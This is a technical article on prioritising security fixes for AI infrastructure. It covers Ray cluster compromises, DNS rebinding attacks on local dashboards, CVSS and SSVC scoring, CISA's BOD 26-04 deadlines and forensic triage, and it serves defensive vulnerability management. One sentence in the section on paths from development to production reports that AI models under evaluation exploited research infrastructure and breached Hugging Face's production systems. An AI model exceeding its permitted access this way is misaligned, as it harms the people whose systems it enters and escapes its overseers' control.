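A flaw in staging or development can be as urgent as one in production if the machine is open to attackers or holds something they can use against production. Both conditions are common in AI work. Many teams repair production first and leave staging and development for later. This rule is often right, and it is easy to apply because an inventory usually records what each machine is for, but it can delay urgent repairs when either condition holds.

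### The case for production first

An attack on production can harm customers immediately. An intruder on Pellworth's gateway could read live requests and steal the provider keys. If the company had to turn the gateway off, every law firm that uses it would lose the service. But if the notebook server were down for a day, a few researchers would have to wait.

Teams also have too few people to fix everything quickly. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) reports an average of eight high or critical flaws in each application that has at least one vulnerable dependency. At that rate, a company with fifty such applications would have 400 flaws to repair and must decide which can wait.

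Attackers may prefer production too. Security Magazine reports that one attack in ten in an earlier Datadog study targeted a non-production environment. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the monitored systems was non-production, because if that share was also one in ten, attackers showed no preference.

Microsoft's *Interpret alerts from scanner tools*, a training text, tells security staff that flaws in non-production environments are typically lower priority. The same list calls for urgent repair of systems that handle sensitive data. These rules conflict when a test server holds real customer records.

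### How severity scales take the environment into account

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has drafted a response playbook for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) describes its time limits:

| Severity | Example | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Active exploitation in production, or confirmed data theft | One hour |
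| High | A confirmed malicious skill | Four hours |
| Medium | | One business day |
| Low | No immediate risk | One week |

Confirmed data theft gets the fastest response wherever it happens, but an attack in progress on a build system would not clearly qualify if nobody has confirmed a theft. The draft is still at version 0.0.0, so the scale may change.

Some security products automatically lower a flaw's score when it is outside production. Datadog's *Severity Scoring* says its cloud product does this, and Aikido's *How is Severity Score Calculated* lists production versus test among its adjustments. In one example, Datadog lowers a score from 9.6 to 7.1 because the service is not in production and does not seem to face the internet.

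Such adjustments can remove most critical alerts. In its 2026 study, Datadog found that only 18% of critical dependency flaws stayed critical, so a team with 100 critical alerts would have 18 left. The environment is only one of the four things that Datadog adjusts for, however. For a flaw with a base score of 9.8, like the vLLM video flaw, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives these results:

| What is true of the flaw or machine | What Datadog changes | New score |
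|---|---|---|
| The machine is not in production | All three losses become "low" | 7.3 |
| The machine is not publicly exposed | A network attack becomes a local one | 8.4 |
| The EPSS score is below 1% | The attack becomes "complex" | 8.1 |
| Not in production and not publicly exposed | Both of the changes above | 5.9 |

Datadog's fourth adjustment, for published exploit code, then lowers each score slightly. For the non-production row, the combined loss is 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ = 0.525, which gives an impact of 3.37 and a total of 7.26, rounded up to 7.3.

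Any one of the first three changes is enough to take the flaw below 9.0, the threshold for "critical", so the 18% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the production label. EPSS may account for a lot of it. Datadog downgraded 98% of critical flaws in .NET dependencies, and cites their low average EPSS scores.

The formula also prevents any flaw outside production from staying critical, which Datadog doesn't mention. With all three losses set to "low", the highest possible score is 8.3. A training cluster full of customer records would get a "low" loss of confidentiality because of its environment label, even if an attacker could copy every record.

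### Attacks on Ray clusters

Companies use the cluster software Ray both to train models and to serve them, so it is a good test of the production-first rule. The dashboard where people submit jobs required no login, and a job can be any command.

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four but disputed CVE-2023-48022, the lack of a required login for submitting jobs. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) records Anyscale's position that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Ray is designed to run submitted code, so on this view an exposed cluster is the operator's mistake.

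Many operators made that mistake. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Most had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, connections that give an attacker a command line. According to TechTarget, Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, but Oligo could see the attackers' commands in the clusters' job histories, which is strong evidence of exploitation.

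The date of the first attack is less certain. The earliest miner Oligo noticed dates from February 21, 2024. Oligo puts the start at September 5, 2023, because an internet address linked to the attack had been accepting connections since then. That doesn't prove that anyone had attacked Ray by then. MITRE's *ShadowRay* also gives September 2023, but it relies on Oligo.

The dispute made the flaw harder to notice. Many scanners skip disputed CVEs, and OSV had no entry for this one when Oligo Security looked. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a May 2026 copy of the record, shows an EPSS score of 92.2% but no KEV listing. The flaw may be missing from KEV because CISA requires a clear remedy and Anyscale had released no fixed version. A team that checked only the KEV catalog would still have called the flaw latent more than two years after attackers began using it.

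The attacks also continued. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that they found in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. It worked as follows:

1. The attackers sent a harmless-looking job to many dashboards. Any cluster that ran it contacted a server the attackers were watching, which told them that the cluster was open.
2. They used Ray's own scheduler to run malware on every machine in the cluster.
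3. The malware limited itself to about 60% of the processors, hid its use of the graphics processors from Ray's dashboard, and downloaded updates every 15 minutes.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, but they had moved to GitHub by November 10. When they lost their repository there on November 17, they created another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The true growth is unclear because some of the servers are honeypots, and because Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the increase elsewhere in the article as tenfold, which doesn't fit those numbers. They confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

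In both campaigns the attackers looked for dashboards that accepted their jobs, whether the company labeled the machine production, staging or development. The label is also a poor guide to what a miner can earn, because training clusters often have a company's most expensive hardware. Oligo found that renting a single GPU machine from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year.

### What is a trusted-network warning worth?

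Other AI software has similar warnings. PyTorch's security policy says its distributed-computing features are meant only for internal communication, and vLLM's security guide tells operators to run multi-machine deployments on an isolated network. These warnings cover traffic between machines, which users have no reason to see. But Ray's warning covered the dashboard where people submit and watch their work, so operators had an ordinary reason to make it accessible.

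Anyscale was right that a firewall would have stopped these attacks from the internet. But a warning only gives a condition for safe use, and somebody still has to check that each machine meets it. Oligo Security found that the industry experts it consulted didn't know about Ray's job interface, and that many ready-made deployment templates could expose the dashboard to the internet by default. Red Hat's approach is more reliable because its AI platform enforces a controlled network around Ray clusters by default.

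Ray's developers have gradually changed their position. Version 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, added optional token authentication, which requires every user and machine to present a shared secret. Someone then obtained a CVE because this protection was off by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the CVE Program withdrew the CVE, partly because the default fitted the vendor's security model.

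Ray is now turning authentication on by default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 does this for most clusters that a program starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 does it for all clusters. In 2.59, a developer who starts a cluster from the command line without a token still gets an open cluster, with a warning. In 2.61, the cluster will not start unless the developer creates a token or deliberately turns authentication off.

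### A web page that could attack a developer's laptop

Keeping Ray off the internet didn't protect every developer. CVE-2025-62593 let a web page run commands on a laptop where Ray accepted connections only from the laptop itself. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how two weaknesses combined:

- Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from controlling another. The attacker got around this with DNS rebinding, which makes a domain name point first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine. The browser then treats the malicious page and the local Ray dashboard as the same site.
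- Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking whether the User-Agent header, in which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". Firefox and Safari let a script change that header. Chrome does not, so the attack didn't work there.

The developer only had to open the page or see a malicious advertisement on another page. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw to the Ray team's long-standing decision not to require authentication for Ray's job interface.

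MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) shows that CISA knew only of proof-of-concept code for the flaw on November 28, 2025. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam writes that local development is where attackers could exploit the flaw, and recommends token authentication there as well as in production. A tool that lowers every score outside production would have lowered this flaw's score on the development machines at risk.

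Version 2.52.0 fixes the flaw, but a team may have older copies it has forgotten. Saglam suggests checking lockfiles, base images, build-system images, and long-running notebook environments.

### How attackers can get from development to production

An attacker on a development machine may need only a password stored there to reach production. Oligo Security found production database credentials on compromised Ray clusters, along with SSH keys and tokens for the payment service Stripe. With the database credentials, an attacker could have copied entire production databases, though Oligo doesn't report that anyone did. According to the clusters' job histories, attackers read the machines' password hashes.

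Ray's new tokens could create a similar link if teams are careless with them. In version 2.61, the `ray up` command launches a cluster and gives it the token from the developer's machine. Ray stores that token as plain text, and it doesn't expire. If the network let them connect, someone who stole the token file from a laptop could submit jobs to the cluster until its operator changed the token.

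Permission to publish can be as useful to an attacker as a production password. Some of the Ray clusters held Hugging Face tokens that could overwrite a company's models, so any system that downloaded those models again could have received an attacker's version. Oligo doesn't report that attackers replaced any models, but the LiteLLM attackers did use a stolen publishing token this way.

Employees' devices can hold similar rights. An attack on npm packages compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. It exposed a code-signing certificate, which a company uses to prove that a program is its own. OpenAI's investigators found no evidence that the attackers had compromised production systems or deployed software. But attackers who could use such a certificate could make their own program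 look official without touching production.

Shared registries and build services also link development to production, because both often fetch software from the same place. Datadog found that 71% of organizations using GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, never pin third-party build steps to an exact version, which leaves them open to attacks like the one on trivy-action. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation exploited a flaw in shared research infrastructure and then breached Hugging Face's production systems, according to The Record.

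If a development machine holds a copy of live data, an attacker can steal it without getting into production. The customers' loss is the same whether someone copies their records from the live database or from a training cluster. Developers also tend to give more people access to the copy, since it was made for people to work with.

### Four questions to ask instead

A team can replace the production label with four questions about each machine:

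- **Exposure:** Can an outsider's input get to the machine, either over the network or in a web page, package or model that someone opens there?
- **Privileges:** What could an attacker's code do on the machine, and which other systems could it control from there?
- **Data:** Does the machine hold live data, or a key that opens it?
- **Path to production:** Could an attacker use the machine to log in to production, or to change what production runs?

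A flaw outside production is as urgent as one in production if an outsider's input can reach it and the answer to any of the other three questions is serious. If an outsider's input can't reach it, the flaw is less urgent, but it should still come before routine work if an attacker already inside the company network could use it to enter production.

Datadog already scores misconfigurations, meaning unsafe settings, in much this way. It estimates likelihood from whether the machine is public and what access an attacker needs, and impact from how many other resources the attacker could then affect. A setting that gives a stranger control of everything in a cloud account gets the highest impact score, whatever the account is for. Datadog's *Severity Modifier Rules* also lets customers downgrade findings on isolated environments. Isolation is a better reason to downgrade a finding than a "staging"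 label, because a team can test for it.

Suppose Pellworth's scanner finds the same flaw, with a base score of 9.8, on all four of its systems. The flaw is in a library that unpacks compressed files, and it lets an attacker run code by means of a malicious file. The staging copy has its own provider keys with a low spending limit, contains only invented contracts, and can download images but not publish them.

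| System | Whose files does it unpack? | What could an attacker's code use? | Score by Datadog's method | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' | Provider keys, live contracts | 9.8 | Urgent |
| Build system | Anyone's, from PyPI | The right to publish the images that production runs | 5.9 | As urgent as the gateway |
| Notebook server | Anyone's, from Hugging Face | The key to the training data | 5.9 | As urgent as the gateway |
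| Staging copy | Pellworth's own test files | Test keys, invented contracts | 5.9 | Can wait |

The scores leave out the small deduction for exploit code. Datadog's method scores the last three systems the same because none of them is in production or publicly exposed. But an attacker who got into the build system could change what every customer uses, while one who got into the staging copy would gain almost nothing.

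The order of repairs may differ from the order of urgency. Pellworth needs the build system to make a fixed image for the gateway, so it should update the build system first. The new image will then pass through staging on its way to production, so the staging copy may get the fix before the gateway does. But if the test failed, repairing the staging copy for its own sake would not be urgent.

Production should still come first when two systems are equally dangerous and only one engineer is available. Pellworth can disconnect the notebook server for a day without affecting customers, which removes most of the danger before anyone installs an update, but it can't do that with the gateway.

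Answering the four questions takes longer than reading a label, but a team answers them once for each system, not once for each flaw. If Pellworth's four systems each had eight serious flaws, the average in Datadog's study, four sets of answers would cover 32 alerts. A company with thousands of machines could group those with the same network access and credentials and assess each group once.

The answers need updating when someone changes a system. If a Pellworth engineer copied a customer's real contracts into staging to reproduce a bug, or opened the staging copy to the internet for a demonstration, waiting would no longer be safe.

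## How do these facts become a deadline?

Once a team knows whether attackers are using a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine and what an intruder could do there, it still has to decide when to install the fix. CISA has published a table that turns four such facts into a deadline, and US federal civilian agencies must meet those deadlines from December 7, 2026. Anyone else can use the table, but it leaves out some facts that matter a lot for AI systems.

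### SSVC, a decision tree instead of a score

The table is a version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method from Carnegie Mellon University. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next update. The method is "stakeholder-specific" because a software maker and a company that runs the software make different decisions and can use different decision trees.

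Someone who disagrees with the result can see which answer caused it. That's harder with a CVSS score of 7.3, which also doesn't indicate when to act. But a tree sorts flaws only into coarse groups. Verma and Hindman (2026) point out in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* that a team with 40 flaws in its most urgent group still has to choose where to start. They work for Securin, which sells a ranking for this purpose, though a team could also use EPSS scores to order the group.

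### CISA's Directive 26-04

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies that replaced the 2021 directive setting deadlines for the KEV catalog. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) lists the old deadlines as 14 days for flaws with recent CVEs and six months for those with CVEs from 2021 or earlier. CISA sometimes set much shorter ones. runZero, where Beardsley now works, counted 31 catalog entries with a three-day deadline by June 10, and calls CISA's earlier reasons for them "a little mysterious".

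The new deadlines also cover flaws that are not in the catalog. They depend on four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- **In KEV:** Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- **Publicly exposed:** Can untrusted parties, or people who haven't logged in, get to the machine over a public network? It doesn't matter where the machine is.
- **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, which are finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it?
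- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or access to all the information on the system? If so, the impact is total. Otherwise it is partial.

Only exposure varies from one machine to another. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency publishes the other three answers for every CVE. But Verma and Hindman put the share of CVEs that CISA has assessed at less than half, which agrees with Garrity's count, so a team often has to answer the questions itself.

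These are CERT/CC's 16 rows, rearranged so that each pair differs only in exposure:

| In KEV? | Automatable? | Technical impact | Publicly exposed? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | No | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | Yes | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | No | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Total | Yes | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | No | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
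| No | Yes | Total | No | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | Yes | 3 days with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | No | 3 days with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days with forensic triage |

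Forensic triage is a quick check of the machine for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The days are calendar days, so weekends and holidays count (IANS Research, *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines*, 2026).

### What the table implies

If "total" counts as a yes, a flaw with three or four yes answers must be fixed within three days. Two yes answers usually mean 14 days, but a flaw that is automatable and gives total control gets 60 days if it is not listed in KEV and the machine is private. One yes answer usually means 60 days, but a KEV listing alone means 14, and total control alone doesn't shorten the deadline.

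For unlisted flaws, public exposure changes the deadline in all four pairs of rows. The largest change is for an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, which must be fixed within 60 days on a private machine and three on an exposed one. For listed flaws, exposure matters in only two of the four pairs. An automatable, total-control flaw that attackers are known to use has a three-day deadline and requires forensic triage even on a private network. This is sensible because an intruder who entered the network some other way could use the flaw to spread quickly.

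Tenable's summary of the table is wrong in two ways. Tenable says that every listed flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed and forensically triaged within three days, regardless of exposure or automation. CERT/CC's table allows 14 days and requires no triage if the machine isn't publicly exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Tenable also says that only flaws meeting none of the four criteria can be deferred, but the table defers some that give total control. An agency that relied on Tenable's summary would do more urgent work than CISA requires.

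The table has no input for whether a machine is in production or staging, so a staging server on the public internet correctly gets the same deadline as an equally exposed production server. But it also has no input for whether a machine holds live data or has a path into production, so it treats all private machines alike.

Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that taking a system off the internet can give an agency a later deadline. It isn't always clear whether a system is publicly exposed, though. runZero asks whether a machine behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw in the firewall. A developer's laptop is also hard to classify, because a malicious web page may be able to attack it even though nobody can connect to it from outside.

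### One flaw on two machines

Suppose someone discloses an automatable flaw in LiteLLM that gives an attacker total control, and both Pellworth's public gateway and its private staging copy have the flaw. Pellworth has decided to follow the table, although it isn't a federal agency.

| | Public gateway | Private staging copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before CISA lists the flaw | 3 days | 60 days |
| After CISA lists the flaw | 3 days with forensic triage | 3 days with forensic triage |

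Pellworth fixes the gateway on day 3 and schedules the staging copy for day 60. If CISA lists the flaw on day 20, the deadline for staging moves to day 23, which is 37 days earlier than planned. Pellworth therefore needs to check the catalog every day for flaws it has postponed. It should also examine the gateway, since attackers could have used the flaw before the fix.

Pellworth could reasonably depart from the table for its staging copy, which holds only test keys and invented contracts and can't publish images. If the private network does keep outsiders away, the fix could wait for the next routine release. The same exception would be a mistake for the build system, because it can change what production runs.

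### Why Kestra got three days and LiteLLM got 14

CISA added flaws in Kestra and LiteLLM to the catalog on September 2, 2026. eSecurity Planet gives the federal deadlines as September 5 for Kestra and September 16 for LiteLLM.

The difference comes from technical impact. CISA judged both flaws automatable, but rated the impact of the Kestra flaw as total and that of the LiteLLM flaw as partial (MITRE, *Kestra*, 2026; MITRE, *LiteLLM*, 2026). Kestra skipped the login check for any address ending in "/configs", so an attacker could create a workflow and run commands with full rights inside its container. In LiteLLM, an attacker with a made-up token could use the gateway's tools but didn't automatically control the gateway.

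The table gives these deadlines, if the time for an unlisted flaw starts when CISA published its values (June 29 for Kestra and July 9 for LiteLLM):

| | Kestra | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, before listing | 3 days (July 2) | 14 days (July 23) |
| Private, before listing | 60 days (August 28) | 60 days (September 7) |
| Exposed, after listing | 3 days with triage (September 5) | 3 days (September 5) |
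| Private, after listing | 3 days with triage (September 5) | 14 days (September 16) |
| Date in the catalog | September 5 | September 16 |

In both cases the catalog date matches the deadline for a machine that isn't exposed to the internet. An agency with a LiteLLM gateway on the internet would have to fix it by September 5, even though the catalog lists September 16. CISA warns about this in the entry. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) reproduces the text of the Kestra entry, which makes each organization responsible for evaluating its machines' internet exposure.

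The Kestra dates also show that the table can prompt an early fix without a listing. An organization that had followed the table since June would have fixed an exposed Kestra server by July 2, eight weeks before Microsoft described a break-in through the flaw. EPSS would have been much less helpful. SOCRadar's page still showed an EPSS score of 1% on September 5, three days after CISA confirmed exploitation.

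### Can anyone meet a three-day deadline?

CISA tested the table on data from one large agency. About 1% of vulnerability instances (presumably each is one flaw on one machine) fell into the three-day group, and Tenable reports that more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Chris Butera of CISA expects the deferrals to give agencies time for the urgent repairs. CISA had discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies beforehand.

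CyberScoop also quotes a LinkedIn post in which Beardsley predicts that three-day deadlines will be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. A rough calculation supports the prediction. The KEV catalog grew from 1,488 entries in January 2026 to 1,726 in late September, or about six a week. Tenable finds that 83% of actively exploited CVEs give total control. If that holds for new catalog entries, about five a week would require action within three days on any exposed machine they affect. No agency runs all the affected products, but a large one could easily face such a deadline every week.

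This doesn't contradict CISA's 1%, which is a share of all the flaws on all the agency's machines at once. An agency can have few urgent flaws and still have to interrupt its work often. Time saved by deferring other repairs doesn't guarantee that the right engineer is available on the right day. September 5, for example, was a Saturday. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, the web programming language.

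Most organizations are much slower. CISA's officials cite Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that organizations fully remediated only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose to 43 days, more than fourteen times the shortest deadline. The true delay is probably longer, since a median of 43 days can't include all the flaws that organizations never finished fixing. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* describes the same problem with average repair times, which leave out flaws that are still open. It also finds that half of the flaws on Windows systems are gone after 36 days, but that this takes 369 days on network appliances.

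A three-day deadline will probably be hardest for small organizations. Erik Nost, an analyst at Forrester, says in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that usually only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet one. But a small AI company may need to update only a few images. Pellworth could replace its gateway's image in an afternoon if the tests pass. Updating a training cluster may take much longer, because a new driver or library can break a training run.

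The directive binds federal civilian agencies, including for systems that other companies host for them. It doesn't apply to contractors directly, but agencies have to review their contracts for any needed changes. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, makes its own vulnerability rules mandatory on December 7 as well, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. An AI company that sells a cloud service to the government may therefore have new obligations even though CISA's directive doesn't apply to it directly.

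The old directive was also less strict than its deadlines suggest. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that it required agencies to report on listed flaws but didn't penalize those that missed a deadline.

### What CVSS version 4 and the fuller SSVC tree add

CVSS version 4 can include many of the same facts if an analyst fills in its optional metrics. The threat metric, exploit maturity, can be attacked, proof-of-concept or unreported. If the analyst leaves it blank, the formula assumes that attackers are using the flaw, so filling it in can only lower the score or leave it the same.

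The environmental metrics let a team replace the base values with ones that fit its own setup. For an isolated machine, it could change the attack vector from network to local. The team can also rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for each machine. A blank rating counts as high, so in practice a team lowers the ratings of its unimportant machines. A training cluster full of customer records would keep a high confidentiality rating even if it is labelled "development".

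SSVC also has more detailed decision trees than the one in the directive. CISA's earlier tree has two questions about consequences. Mission prevalence measures how much an organization's essential work depends on the affected software, and public well-being covers physical, psychological, environmental and financial harm to people. Verma and Hindman note that CISA dropped both questions and added one about exposure. CISA also replaced the three possible answers about exploitation with a yes-or-no question about whether the flaw is in the catalog.

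| | CVSS version 4 with all metrics | CISA's earlier SSVC tree | Directive 26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Attacked, proof-of-concept or unreported | Active, proof-of-concept or none | In KEV or not |
| Public exposure | Through a modified attack vector | Not included | Yes or no |
| Importance of the machine | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability | Mission prevalence | Not included |
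| Harm to people | A "safety" value for effects on other systems | Public well-being | Not included |
| Result | A score from 0 to 10 | One of four priorities, from "Track" to "Act" | A deadline |

CVSS version 4 comes closest to including a path to production, because it rates damage to other systems separately from damage to the vulnerable one. Pellworth could give its build system the highest values for damage to other systems. Neither SSVC tree in the table has a question for this.

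CISA still had a good reason to prefer exposure. A network scan can show whether outsiders can connect to a machine, while two managers may disagree about whether its work is essential. A rule for more than a hundred agencies has to produce similar results in all of them. A single company doesn't have that problem, and it would lose useful information if it ignored what its machines do. That information matters even more when an AI system could hurt someone. The directive gives the same deadline to a hospital's diagnostic model and a chatbot that recommends films if they have the same flaw and exposure.

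### Late listings and missing patches

The directive depends on a catalog that is often late. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, objects that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. In runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, Beardsley recalls that listings take time partly because CISA has to check its other conditions for a listing as well as the attack.

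The table limits the harm from a late listing where the danger is greatest, because an exposed machine with an automatable, total-control flaw gets three days either way. The listing adds only the forensic triage. The delay matters much more for a private machine with a flaw that gives total control but isn't automatable, because the listing changes its deadline from the next upgrade to 14 days. A company outside the government can reduce this problem by answering "yes" to the KEV question when any list it trusts, such as VulnCheck's, has evidence of exploitation. For Langflow, that would have covered twelve flaws in August 2026, when CISA had listed six.

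Wiley Rein also objects that a three-day deadline assumes a patch exists. A listed flaw usually has one, since CISA requires a remedy before listing. If no mitigation is available, the required action for Kestra is to stop using the product. CISA also invites agencies with serious difficulties to contact it.

Deadlines are harder to set for unlisted flaws, such as the missing login in Ray. By CERT/CC's definitions, this flaw is automatable and gives total control, so the deadline for an exposed cluster is three days. The flaw had no patch for more than two years, but an operator could still put the cluster behind a firewall, which would stop attacks from the internet and extend the deadline to 60 days. That would leave time to set up the authentication that newer versions offer.

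### Malicious packages have no row

The directive identifies vulnerabilities by CVE, so a malicious package without one, such as LiteLLM's March releases, has no place in the table.

Adding such packages to the table wouldn't help much. The table's deadlines are meant for fixing a flaw before an attacker uses it, and three days would be far too long to leave a stolen publishing credential in use. Pellworth should handle these cases as security incidents from the start, without calculating a deadline.

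### Is it safe to defer flaws that attackers can combine?

The table covers one flaw at a time, but attackers often combine several. Verma and Hindman illustrate this with an IBM web server flaw and a Windows flaw, neither of them in the KEV catalog. An attacker could use the IBM flaw to enter through a public server and the Windows flaw to gain control of the internal network. Verma and Hindman argue that an agency could postpone fixing both because neither is known to have been exploited.

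The example is weaker than it looks. In it, the IBM flaw lets an attacker run code on an internet-facing server. If that amounts to total control, the table gives the agency 14 days to fix the flaw, or three if attackers can automate the attack. The agency would therefore have to close this route to the Windows flaw fairly soon. But the Windows flaw itself could still wait for the next upgrade if attackers can't automate its use, and an attacker with a stolen password could reach it without the IBM flaw.

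LiteLLM is a better example. An analyst who looked only at CVE-2026-42271 might decide that attackers can't automate the attack, because it requires a login. Before the flaw is listed, that decision would give an exposed gateway a 14-day deadline. But the Starlette flaw removes the login requirement, so the deadline should be three days. Verma and Hindman note that when an attack needs a chain of flaws, SSVC's guidance is to judge whether the whole chain can be automated. A team can do the same whenever it knows that two flaws on a machine work together.

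Butera's argument for deferral is still strong. Organizations fully fix only 26% of the flaws that attackers are known to use, so they are already postponing a great deal of work, and often the wrong work. Deferral at least directs the delay towards flaws that are unlisted, private and hard to automate. The risk depends on how long it takes for the "next system upgrade" to arrive. If Pellworth rebuilds its images every week, a deferred flaw in an image lasts a few days, but one on a training cluster that nobody wants to disturb could last a year.

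A team can keep most of the savings with two changes to the table. It can set a maximum wait for deferred flaws, such as 90 days, and it can count a machine as exposed if it regularly opens files from strangers. The flaw in Pellworth's file-unpacking library shows the effect of the second change. Suppose the flaw is unlisted, gives total control and isn't automatable:

| System | Deadline in CISA's table | Deadline if strangers' files count as exposure |
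|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 14 days | 14 days |
| Build system | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| Notebook server | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| Staging copy | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade, within 90 days |

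## How can a team tell whether it has already been attacked?

A patch prevents new attacks through a flaw, but it doesn't undo one that has already succeeded. An intruder may have added an SSH key or a scheduled task that still works after the update. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March made similar lasting changes. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack targets litellm library to steal cloud credentials* tells users to remove two files, sysmon.py and sysmon.service, and to look for unauthorized pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Going back to a clean version of LiteLLM would not remove the files or the pods. Stolen keys also keep working until someone revokes them.

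For the most dangerous exploited flaws, CISA's directive therefore requires forensic triage as well as a fix. The directive is vague about what triage involves, but IANS Research expects it to consist mostly of searching logs for indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file names that investigators have linked to earlier attacks. After the March attack, for example, HiddenLayer told Kubernetes users to look for pods with names beginning "node-setup-". Such a search is quick, but an attacker can avoid it by choosing another name.

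### CISA's 72-hour sequence

CISA's implementation guidance recommends more than a search for indicators. Inside Privacy sets out its six steps, with the hours counted from the moment CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog:

| Hours after listing | Step | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Scoping | Decides whether the flaw requires triage, calls in the response team and sets up communications that don't rely on possibly compromised systems |
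| 2–24 | Preserving evidence | Copies volatile data, which disappears when a computer is turned off |
| 2–24 | Patching | Installs critical patches once it has the evidence |
| 6–24 | Containment | Begins to isolate affected systems and records each action |
| 24–48 | Analysis | Looks for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, ways of getting back in and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Escalation decision | Writes a report with a timeline, findings and recommended next steps |

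Collecting evidence comes before patching because installing an update usually means restarting the program. A restart erases the list of running processes and open connections, and it can also erase malware that exists only in memory.

CISA also warns that careless containment can destroy evidence or alert the attacker. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts more weight on speed and recommends having at least one containment action that a team can complete within 60 minutes, before it knows the cause. Microsoft is mainly concerned with models that produce harmful output, where every hour of delay does more harm. Acting quickly also seems right for a gateway full of provider keys, because revoking the keys may alert the thief but doesn't erase anything on the gateway. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's own earlier response playbooks include changing passwords and keys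 in the containment phase.

At the end of the 72 hours, the team decides whether to open a full investigation. Opening one may also start the deadlines for legally required reports. The team's own report should distinguish between "we found nothing" and "we had no records to examine".

The timetable's weakness is that it starts with the listing rather than the attacks. VulnCheck had listed Langflow's CVE-2025-34291 as exploited by January 23, 2026, but CISA didn't list it until May 21, 118 days later. A company that kept logs for 90 days and waited for CISA would have had none from before February 20, and so would have missed the first four weeks of known attacks.

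Early patching can cause a similar loss. In the earlier example, Pellworth fixed its gateway on day 3 and CISA listed the flaw on day 20. By then the old container and its memory were gone. A team should save a copy of the memory and disk whenever it urgently patches a publicly exposed machine, even if the flaw isn't on any list yet.

### What to examine on an AI system

| Where to look | Possible sign of an intruder | Why a search might miss it |
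|---|---|---|
| Gateway and tool-call logs | A key used for unfamiliar models, or for far more text than usual | A thief can take a provider key and bypass the gateway |
| Processes on the inference server | A command shell or download program started by the model server | Malware can have a familiar name |
| Graphics-processor load | Heavy use when nobody has scheduled a job | Malware can limit its own use |
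| Outbound connections | A server contacting an address it has never used before | The attacker may use a popular cloud service |
| Cloud and provider records | A key used from a new address | The account may not record every kind of request |
| Model files | A hash that differs from the one on record | Nobody recorded a hash when the model arrived |

CoSAI recommends logging tool calls (a model's requests to use an outside program or service) along with the time, the user or machine responsible, the model version and the number of tokens. It also advises keeping the model's raw output, because the same prompt may produce a different answer when an investigator runs it again.

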